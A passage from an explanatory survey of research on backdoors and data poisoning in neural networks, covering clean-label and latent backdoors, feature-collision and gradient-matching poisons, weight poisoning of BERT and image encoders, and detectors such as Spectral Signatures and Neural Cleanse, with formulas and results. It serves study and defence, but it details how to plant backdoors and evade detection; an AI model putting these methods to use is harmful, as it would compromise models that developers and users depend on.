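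For example, suppose the attacker wants a sticker to make the sign classifier output "stop", and puts it on correctly labelled stop signs. These already score 3, so training gives the sticker little weight. But if the attacker first alters the pictures so that the network classifies them as speed-limit signs, they score −3. To classify them correctly as "stop", the network has to learn to add more than 3 points for the sticker. It will then also classify a genuine speed-limit sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

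Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels to mislead a separately trained network, while limiting the total change so that a person would still agree with the label. The second method worked better, and with 75 correctly labelled images it succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

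In those tests the trigger was a visible black-and-white pattern in one corner. Two changes made the attack more practical:

- The researchers made the pattern much fainter in the training images. The attack then needed about 300 images, or 0.6% of the training data. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, showing the full-strength pattern at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%.
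- They repeated the pattern in all four corners. Developers often train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, which made a pattern in one corner useless. With four corners, the cropping and flipping actually helped the attack, perhaps because the images became harder to learn in other ways.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% with cropping and flipping and 87% without them, unless the attacker poisoned every image in a class. In that case, the network relied completely on the trigger and could no longer recognise that class without it.

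The researchers also checked whether the network had learned a shortcut. Throughout training, it classified the poisoned images correctly with the trigger and badly without it, although it classified ordinary test images well.

This attacker no longer needs wrong labels but knows more than Chen's insider, including the network's design, the training procedure and what the data look like. When the attacker worked from a different design and a different dataset, the attack was weaker but still worked better than simply stamping unaltered images.

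### Looking for poison in the network's features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for outliers among the features that the trained network extracts, whereas Chen and colleagues had looked among the images themselves. A one-pixel trigger is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between photographs, but the network learns to amplify it because it determines the label.

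Their defender has a suspicious training set and trains the network in-house. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take one class at a time and record each example's features, as a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average for the class.
4. Find the direction in which the examples vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
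6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

Suppose a class contains 95 real birds and 5 planes that carry the trigger and the label "bird". The features of each group have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the averages of the two groups are 12 units apart. The planes shift the class average 0.6 units towards them. The variance of the whole class along the line between the two groups is almost 8, so this becomes the main direction. A typical bird scores between 1 and 2, and a typical plane scores about 130.

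Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates poisoned examples from clean ones when the distance between the two groups' averages is at least √(6/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the poisoned share of the class. That is about 11 standard deviations for 5% poison and 24 for 1%. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, because fewer poisoned examples contribute less to the overall variation.

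They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to a class of 5,000. In one run, 250 images of horses with a trigger and the label "deer" gave an attack success rate of 99.3%. The method removed all of them, and the rate fell to 1.1%, against 1.0% for a network trained without poison. In all the runs they list for their main type of network, the final rate was within 1.5 percentage points of a clean network's. Clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%.

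The method didn't always find every poisoned image. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250 poisoned planes among the birds, though the trigger then worked only 2% of the time. With a trigger that is easier to learn, 57 images might be enough for the attack to work, since Turner and colleagues needed only 75.

The defender also has to guess how many images are poisoned. The method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the guess is 250 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the method deletes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. That did little harm on CIFAR-10, but it could matter for a class with few examples.

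### Reconstructing the trigger

Spectral Signatures might catch the insider Chen described, but it doesn't help the customer in *BadNets*, because the customer never sees the stamped images. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, assumes that the defender has only the finished network and some correctly labelled images.

Their idea follows from the shortcut. Turning pictures of every other class into "speed limit" normally takes large changes. If a small sticker does it for any picture, the smallest change that works can't be larger than the sticker. The defender can therefore look for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach:

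1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to images from all the other classes.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, it is probably a trigger, and its label is the attacker's target.

The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m together. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is (1 − m)x + mΔ, where x is the original. A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search looks for the smallest mask that still changes the label. If nine labels in a digit classifier require patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth requires only 4, the tenth is the suspected target of a backdoor.

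The method also gives the defender an approximate copy of the trigger, which may be slightly smaller than the original or look different. Wang and colleagues used this copy to find which neurons the trigger activates. They could then block inputs that activate the same neurons, or repair the network so that it no longer responds to the trigger.

The approach depends on the trigger being small, working on images of every class and leading to only a few of the labels. Some of the attacks described above don't meet these conditions. Chen's blended pattern covers every pixel. In the attack that turned each digit into the next, the same trigger sent different digits to different labels, changing a 3 into a 4 and a 7 into an 8. Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker might limit a trigger to certain classes and proposed an adjusted search for such triggers. The method also takes a lot of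 computation because it runs one search per label, which means 1,283 searches for Chen's face-recognition system.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which shares two authors with *BadNets*, tried to disable backdoors by removing neurons that contribute little on clean images, since these may be the ones that detect the trigger, and then fine-tuning the network. This stopped most targeted attacks completely. For an attack that made a traffic-sign classifier give any wrong answer, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%. Against an attacker who had prepared for pruning, it cut the rate from 90% to 37%.

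The defence can also damage the network. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a traffic-sign classifier of their own, ordinary performance dropped rapidly.

### Attackers adapt

Each of these defences assumes something about what a backdoor looks like, and researchers soon built attacks that broke those assumptions. *Spectral Signatures* needs poisoned and clean examples to have clearly different features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The test placed 100 poisoned images among 800, specified which class to check, and let the defence flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and for one pair it flagged about half.

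In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that features separate poisoned from clean examples for many existing attacks. They then designed attacks to prevent this separation by weakening the link between the trigger and the target label during training and by using more varied triggers. Defences that relied on the separation performed poorly against them.

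Methods that reconstruct triggers have a similar weakness. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods search for a fixed pattern of pixels, so these methods miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, which affects each picture differently.

A perfect detector may be impossible even in principle. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Suppose most photographs of one breed of dog in a training set show a red collar. A network may learn to use the collar as a shortcut, whether an attacker chose those photographs or the breed's owners happen to like red. The defender therefore needs some other reason to call the pattern an attack.

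### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved the stronger result that a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any machine learning model. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The trainer builds a signature check into the model, which changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key has no practical way to create such an input, so the model seems normal whatever inputs the tester tries.

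That construction hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model. For some simpler methods, which train a model on top of randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from someone with the training data and every parameter. The trainer there follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. They also require an attacker who controls training, as in *BadNets*. An insider who can only add a few photographs can't build in a signature check or choose the random numbers.

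Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an insider could not get the same protection through poisoned labels alone. For the backdoor to work, the victim's network has to learn the rule for which inputs count as triggers from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the victim's network, and the attack fails.

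Kaneko's experiments with four language models fitted this pattern. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument covers attacks that work through wrong labels, but not poisoned images that the attacker has optimised using a secret. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rather than detecting a backdoor. The defender also needs examples of inputs with the trigger, which may become available only after someone has used the backdoor.

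### Image backdoor detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the early detectors as starting points. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies Tran and colleagues' method to models that process computer code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave a 100% attack success rate in every set-up tested. For image classifiers, the 2023 objection still holds. A detector can catch backdoors that fit its assumptions, but a clean result doesn't rule out an attacker who knew which detector the defender would use. A company that trains its own classifier can at least inspect the data and retrain without the suspicious examples, while one that downloads a finished model depends much more on trusting the publisher.

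## Poison Frogs and correctly labelled poison aimed at one image

Even an honestly trained public model can help an attacker. A developer with only a few hundred labelled images often adapts a downloaded network by replacing the last layer and keeping the rest, much as the victim in *BadNets* did. The developer's training doesn't change the parameters of the kept layers, which form a frozen feature extractor. The new last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the features.

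The attacker can download the same extractor and get exactly the features the victim's model will compute for any image. The attacker can then design a misleading image without seeing any of the victim's training data.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes a classifier get one chosen photograph wrong. The attacker can't choose labels and, unlike someone using a clean-label backdoor, never alters the photograph they want the model to misread. They could leave a poisoned image on the web and wait for a developer to collect it and label it correctly.

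### Feature collision

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call a certain photograph of a fish a dog. That photograph is the target, t. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, the base b, and changes its pixels to make the poisoned image p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features the extractor computes for an image x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the fish. The second is the squared distance between the poisoned image's pixels and those of the original dog picture. Keeping this second distance small ensures that a person will still label the image "dog". A higher β gives a cleaner-looking image whose features may be further from the fish's.

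The search alternates between changing the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to the fish's and moving every pixel part of the way back towards the dog picture. This can work because the extractor is so complex that two images can look quite different and still have almost the same features. Researchers call the method feature collision.

The developer then adds the poisoned image to the training set with the label "dog". Suppose the last layer gives fish positive scores and dogs negative ones, and training brings the poisoned image's score down to −2. If the target differs from the poisoned image by 0.1 in a single feature, and that feature has a weight of 3, their scores differ by 0.3. The target's score is therefore also negative, and the model classifies the fish as a dog.

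Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network called InceptionV3, with 900 training images of dogs and 900 of fish. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each using one poisoned image and a different target. The model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Its accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

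The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so training could always find weights that classified every training image correctly, including a dog whose features looked like a fish's. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success isn't generally possible. With many more images than weights, the layer might misclassify the poisoned image and still classify the target correctly.

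### Training the whole network

If the developer retrains every layer, the features can change too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network for CIFAR-10, using poisoned frog images to make the network classify an airplane as a frog. One poisoned image wasn't enough. Its features matched the airplane's before retraining, but retraining changed the early layers until the poisoned image's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes.

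Training the whole network therefore works against the attacker. The poison relies on a flaw in the extractor that makes a frog resemble an airplane, and training the network to label that frog correctly can reduce its error by fixing the flaw. If the extractor is frozen, training can only move the boundary between the classes. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average with a frozen extractor, but by only a fraction of a degree when the whole network could change.

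To make the repair harder, the attacker used many poisoned images made from different frogs and blended a faint copy of the airplane into each one. This made it harder for the network to separate all of the poisoned frogs from the airplane, and the airplane's features moved towards the frogs'. With 50 poisoned images and the target blended in at 30% opacity, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. It worked on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. About 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded.

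In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when the researchers left out the blending or the feature matching, or made all the poisoned images from the same frog. The blending also makes the "correct label" less convincing. Shafahi and colleagues admit that some of the poisoned frogs don't look clean, although a reviewer who didn't know the target might not recognise what was wrong with them.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

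*Poison Frogs* exploited transfer learning, in which the victim starts from an existing model. The attacker knew that model's parameters, so the paper didn't show that poison designed against one model would work on another that the attacker hadn't seen. Researchers also say that an attack "transfers" when it does this, which is a different use of the word from "transfer learning".

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who has no access to the victim's model and designs the poison against many substitute models at once. Feature collision worked poorly here, because an image that matches the target in every substitute may not match it in the victim's model. Forcing a match in so many models also left visible traces. When the researchers altered pictures of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, parts of the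 fish showed up in the hook pictures.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues found that the poisoned images don't need to be close to the target if they surround it. Suppose an extractor computes only two features, and three poisoned pictures of ships have the features (0, 0), (5, 1) and (1, 5). The target is a frog with the features (2, 2), which is the average of the three. Since the last layer is linear, the frog's score is also the average of the ships' scores. If the layer classifies all three pictures as ships, it has to classify the frog as a ship too.

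The weights in the average can differ. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1, every linear classifier that gives the poisoned images the same label will also give it to the target. These averages fill a shape with the poisoned images at its corners, a triangle in the example and a convex polytope in general. If the target is outside the shape, at least one linear classifier can separate it from all the poisoned images.

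Their attack, Convex Polytope, searches for poisoned images p₁ to pₖ and weights c that minimise

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where fᵢ is the extractor of substitute model i. Each model has its own weights, so the target can be at a different place inside the shape in each one. The attacker also switches off random neurons in the substitutes during the search, a technique called dropout, which is a cheap way to imitate a larger collection of models.

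In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the victim fine-tuned a model on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. The attacker had altered five of the ship images, which were 1% of the training set and 10% of the ships. The attacker used 18 substitute models of six designs, and the poison was tested on eight victim models, two of which had designs that weren't among the substitutes. With a frozen extractor, feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time, whereas Convex Polytope's success rate approached or exceeded 50% on most models.

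When the victim retrained the whole network, matching the features of the last layer rarely worked. Surrounding the target in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% for victims whose architecture was among the substitutes. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose architecture is rather different.

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that Convex Polytope does nothing to centre the target once it is just inside the shape. In the triangle example, a frog at (3, 3) meets the condition but lies on the edge, halfway between (5, 1) and (1, 5). If the victim's model computes slightly different features, the frog may end up outside. A frog at (2, 2) has some room in every direction.

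Their attack therefore fixes all the weights at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the centre and removes the slowest part of the calculation. When the victim retrained the whole network, the stronger version of the attack raised the average success rate by about 27 percentage points and cut the computing time from 1,180 minutes to 98. With a frozen extractor, the success rate rose by only about 7 points. The researchers also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Success generally increased as the weights became more equal, which suggests that some of the gain comes from centring the target rather than just from fixing the weights.

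All these substitutes were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained them on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. That is probably a better estimate of the success rate for an attacker who doesn't know where the victim's model came from.

The researchers also tested the attack on new views of the same object. They used photographs of cars taken from all angles and designed the poison around the average features of five views of one car. With a frozen extractor and still only five poisoned images, the attack worked on about half of the views not used to design the poison, at least 16 percentage points more than when the attacker had only one view.

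One defence compares each training image with the images whose features are most similar, and deletes it if its label isn't the most common one among them. This removes a poisoned ship image whose nearest neighbours are mostly frogs. Using ten neighbours per image stopped Bullseye Polytope completely when there were five poisoned images, and deleted about 26 of the 500 training images. Against ten poisoned images, the defender had to compare each training image with about 22 neighbours. The defence is likely to fail if the poisoned images outnumber the genuine images of the target's class, because the poisoned images then become each other's neighbours.

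### Gradient matching

These attacks rely on features the network has already learned. A developer who trains a network from scratch begins with random parameters, so the attacker can't know in advance what the features will be. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first to report successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained this way. It simulates a few steps of the victim's training and calculates how changes to the poison would affect the result. It repeats this for many models at different stages of training, which takes an enormous amount of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts the amount at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data.

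Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. Networks learn in small steps based on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter changed. Training on the target with the wrong label would teach the network the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't add that mislabelled image, but can alter correctly labelled images so that together they push the parameters in the same direction.

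Suppose a model has only two parameters, and training on the mislabelled target would move them by (2, 1). One poisoned image moves them by (3, 0) and another by (1, 2). Neither points in quite the right direction, but together they move the parameters by (4, 2), which does. The attack minimises

1 − cos(g, Σᵢ gᵢ)

where g is the gradient for the mislabelled target and gᵢ is the gradient for poisoned image i with its correct label. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores the length of the gradients, which varies a lot during training.

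The attacker needs only one trained network of the same design as the victim's, and matches the directions at that network's parameters. The victim's parameters change during training, so the match might not last. Geiping and colleagues found that the average cosine between the directions stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network. In a network trained on clean data, it became negative after the early stages.

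They also had to allow for random cropping and flipping. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack always worked when the victim used the images as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim cropped and flipped them. When the attacker cropped and flipped them in the same way while designing the poison, the success rate rose to 91%. Under similar conditions, using the *Poison Frogs* or Bullseye Polytope objective instead of gradient matching gave success rates below 4%.

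The faster calculation made it possible to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. The attack worked 80% of the time on a common network called ResNet-18, with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Designing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*.

The 80% figure comes from only ten target images, with one training run for each. The poisoning rate also makes the attack look smaller than it was. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class is 0.1% of the data. All the poisoned images came from the class the attacker wanted the network to choose, so the attacker altered about half of that class. Someone who posts a few pictures online couldn't alter that much of a class, but someone who supplies most of the pictures of an unusual object might.

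Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They allowed larger pixel changes and trained the model five times for one target. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one run and among its top five in every run.

Deleting outliers hardly helped. In a CIFAR-10 test where 40% of a class was poisoned, a filter removed 500 images from that class, and 248 of them were poisoned. Deleting 500 at random would have removed 200 poisoned images. Differential privacy, here meaning noise added to each training step to limit the influence of individual examples, reduced the attack's success rate. But lowering that rate below 15% also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

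### A common benchmark

Each of these papers used its own choice of networks, datasets and target images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated four earlier attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one thing at a time. Feature collision initially had a success rate of 92%, and Convex Polytope 88%. With more standard training, including random crops and flips, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

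Schwarzschild and colleagues had several other objections:

- Some papers tested "transfer learning" by fine-tuning a model on the same data that it had already learned from.
- Some supposedly clean images had obvious distortions. One poisoned cat was unrecognisable.
- The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and mostly the same pair of classes. Success varied a lot between pairs.
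- A fixed poisoning rate didn't make results comparable. When the researchers kept it at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success showed no consistent trend, and the better of two attacks on one size could be the worse on another.

Their benchmark gives every attack the same randomly chosen targets and limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255. The attacker sees one model. In the transfer-learning tests the victim freezes either that model's extractor or one the attacker hasn't seen, and fine-tunes on classes that weren't in the pre-training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker can poison 25 of 2,500 fine-tuning images, or 500 of 50,000 when the victim trains from scratch. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and the attacker can poison 250 of its images. These are the success rates:

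| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

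Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching in the last column is surprising, since it was designed for transfer learning. But that test had only 25 trials, so the difference is three successful attacks. Neither of the two clean-label backdoor attacks in the benchmark exceeded a 10% success rate in any of the six tests.

The low figures for unseen extractors are partly due to the rules, which let the attacker see only one model, while the polytope attacks rely on many substitutes. Extra models helped gradient matching too. When Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves, poison made using a single ResNet-18 worked 8% of the time on VGG11, a different design. Poison made using six models of three designs, including VGG11, worked 35% of the time.

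Knowing the exact parameters mattered even more than knowing the design. The benchmark's Bullseye Polytope poison worked 85% of the time on the attacker's own ResNet-18, but 10% of the time when Aghakhani and colleagues tried it on another ResNet-18 with different parameters. A developer who trains a private extractor is therefore much harder to attack this way than one who freezes a popular public model, which the attacker can also download.

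## Latent Backdoors and pre-trained models that stay poisoned after retraining

Few developers have the data or hardware to train their own extractor, so most retrain a public model. If the publisher put a backdoor in that model, retraining could remove it by changing the parameters that detect the trigger or by replacing the final layers, which link the trigger to a class. Replacing the final layers alone weakened the *BadNets* backdoor on Swedish traffic signs. Later attackers designed backdoors that would survive the user's retraining, or even be completed by it.

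These attackers train the model themselves and publish it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* uses the term data poisoning only when the attacker changes only the training data and the victim does the training. If the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over the resulting model, the review calls it model poisoning, and all the main attacks below fit that definition. A publisher can poison any share of the data and train for any objective, so a low poisoning rate matters much less to them than to someone who plants a few images on the web.

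### A backdoor for a class that doesn't exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, proposed the latent backdoor, which does nothing until a user retrains the model. Suppose an attacker wants a company's face-recognition door to mistake them for a certain employee. The company plans to adapt a public model that recognises celebrities. The employee isn't a celebrity, so the public model has no class for the attacker to target, but the attacker does have some photographs of the employee. The attack has five steps:

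1. Retrain the public model with a temporary last layer that includes the employee, using photographs of the employee and of other people.
2. Choose one of the inner layers. Design a small square pattern that brings this layer's output for any face as close as possible to its output for the employee.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to make the match closer.
4. Put the original last layer back, which removes the employee from the list of classes.
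5. Publish the model, and advise users to freeze every layer up to the chosen one or beyond.

In the third step, the attacker minimises

ℓ(x, y) + λ‖f(x′) − φ‖²

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss on a photograph x with its correct label y, and x′ is the same photograph with the square added. The output of the chosen layer is f, and φ is its average output for the employee. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second ties the trigger to the employee's features.

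Suppose the chosen layer outputs only two numbers, which are about (4, 1) for photographs of the employee. After the third step, they are also about (4, 1) for any face with the square. The company then trains a new last layer on photographs of its staff, and this layer learns that (4, 1) means the employee. This training completes the backdoor, so the model identifies any face with the square as the employee, even though none of the company's photographs contains the square.

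Yao and colleagues tested four pairs of tasks. They retrained a model for the digits 0 to 4 to recognize 5 to 9, and a model for German traffic signs to recognize American ones. They also adapted a celebrity face model to 65 other public figures and, separately, to photographs of human irises. Retraining updated only the last one or two layers.

| User's task | Attacker's images of the target | Attack success rate | Success rate with one image | Clean accuracy, honest public model | Clean accuracy, backdoored public model |
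|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The researchers describe the two versions' accuracy on clean inputs as comparable, but the backdoored face model made about three times as many mistakes as the one without the backdoor. Still, a user would discover this only by adapting a model without the backdoor to the same task.

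In those tests, the attacker's images of the target came from the same source as the user's, but the attack also had a high success rate when they came from elsewhere. It worked every time with phone photographs of American stop signs, and 90.8% of the time with irises cropped from headshots found online. The researchers also imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president but doesn't know who will win the election. Targeting one politician worked 99.8% of the time. When the attacker planted backdoors for nine politicians in the same model, the success rate fell to 60%.

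The trigger was always a computed pattern covering 4% of the image, in the bottom right corner. These results therefore give little evidence about whether a printed sticker would work on a real face or sign. The exact pattern matters, because random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time in the traffic-sign test.

The attack's success depends on which layers the user freezes. The face model has 16 layers, and the attacker tied the trigger to the 14th. The backdoor worked every time when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers, but the success rate fell to zero when the user retrained any layer before the 14th. Attackers would prefer to use an earlier layer, but those layers have much larger outputs, and the researchers couldn't get the optimisation to work there. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might manage it.

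Retraining every layer would be the safest choice, but a user with few images risks overfitting, which means the model fits the training images closely and does worse on new ones. In the researchers' test, accuracy dropped as the user retrained more layers.

### Language models that the user retrains completely

Users of language models commonly retrain every layer, so an attacker can't rely on any layers staying frozen. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) looked for a backdoor that would survive this retraining. Their attacker publishes a poisoned version of BERT, a language model from Google, perhaps as a copy of the original or as a version for a particular field. The user then fine-tunes it to classify text. The attacker knows the kind of task but not the training settings the user will choose.

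This is another two-level problem, except that the attacker chooses the parameters from which the victim's training starts. Solving it exactly would mean simulating the whole of fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues considered only the first step. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_F the user's fine-tuning loss. A training step of size η changes the poisoning loss by approximately

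−η ∇L_P · ∇L_F

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If the product of the two gradients is negative, the user's training raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor. With gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), for example, the product is −1, and a step of size 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for negative products and minimises

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_F)

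This steers the attacker towards parameters where fine-tuning doesn't weaken the backdoor, at least at first. An attacker without the user's data can estimate L_F from a similar dataset.

The second part of the method changes the embeddings of the trigger words, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words and word fragments. Kurita and colleagues used rare two-letter strings as triggers. These seldom appear in the user's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings. Before poisoning the model, the attacker replaces these embeddings with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired answer. For a positive review, these include words such as "great" and "amazing", so the model already treats the trigger much like praise when the poisoning starts.

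The table shows how often the trigger changed the answer to the one the attacker wanted. "Plain poisoning" means training on poisoned examples with neither addition.

| User's task | Data the attacker has | Plain poisoning | With the penalty | With the penalty and new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The user's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
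| Offensive posts | The user's | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive posts | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Offensive posts | Other tweets | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Spam | The user's | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Other emails | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

The full method kept ordinary performance close to normal on reviews and offensive posts, even when the attacker had only a similar dataset. The spam attack was much less practical. Plain poisoning ruined the spam filter despite its apparent success, cutting the filter's F1 score, which combines missed spam and false alarms, from 99 to 41. The full method kept the score at 98.8 when the attacker had the user's emails, but with other emails the score fell to 68.8, low enough that a user would surely reject the filter. Kurita and colleagues suspected that spam is hard to disguise because its wording gives such a strong signal.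 They also needed 30 trigger words per example, though each example was a chain of several emails.

Plain poisoning, the method in these tests closest to ordinary data poisoning, worked every time on film reviews when the attacker trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses or on Amazon product reviews. A backdoor can therefore survive fine-tuning even if nobody designed it to. But half of the attacker's training examples contained triggers, and few outsiders could poison that large a share of the data.

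### Backdoors for any later task

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the user's task. A BERT classifier usually uses only one part of the model's output, a list of 768 numbers for a special token at the start of the text. The attack makes the model output the same list, for example 768 ones, whenever the text contains a trigger. Any classifier built on that output will then give every text with the trigger the same label.

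To plant the backdoor, the attacker makes two copies of BERT and freezes one as a reference. The other copy learns to match the reference on ordinary text. On text with a trigger, it learns to produce the chosen list for the special token and to match the reference for every other token. The attacker needs only ordinary text, without labels. Most of the experiments used 280,000 pieces of text, 180,000 of which contained triggers.

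The label a trigger produces depends on the last layer, which the user trains, so the attacker can only discover it by sending messages to the finished system. Using several triggers with different outputs improves the chance that one produces the label the attacker wants. Suppose the pre-trained model outputs four numbers, and the user's last layer calculates a score with the weights (2, −1, 1, 1) and adds 0.5. A trigger with the output (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 3.5, and one with the output (−1, −1, −1, −1) scores −2.5. If a positive score means "legitimate" and a negative one means "spam", the first trigger gets an email through the filter and the second gets it blocked.

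With eight triggers, the attacker could reach 95% of the labels on average in a four-class news task and 68% in a nine-class task. With 16 triggers, the average for the nine-class task rose to 82%.

The researchers counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the predicted label, since one insertion may have little effect on a long text. They compared their attack with the full method of Kurita and colleagues, which they trained on short film reviews. Both attacks needed one insertion on film reviews. On product reviews, the new attack needed 1.3 on average and the older one 2.4. On abusive tweets, the figures were 1.1 and 6.3. Long emails were harder for both attacks, and even the new one needed five or six insertions.

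Shen and colleagues uploaded backdoored models, clearly marked as such, to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. They report that anyone could download the models and that Hugging Face confirmed the threat was serious.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked image encoders, which turn pictures into features and learn to do so without labels. One encoder can serve many later tasks, but this attacker has to choose a task and a class in advance and needs at least one picture of that class, the reference image r. The attack starts from a clean encoder f and trains a backdoored version f′ to maximise the average of

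s(f′(x′), f′(r)) + s(f′(r), f(r)) + s(f′(x), f(x))

where s measures how similar two lists of features are, x is an ordinary picture, and x′ is the same picture with the trigger. The first term makes pictures with the trigger resemble the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to the original ones, so that the user's classifier will still recognise it. The third does the same for ordinary pictures.

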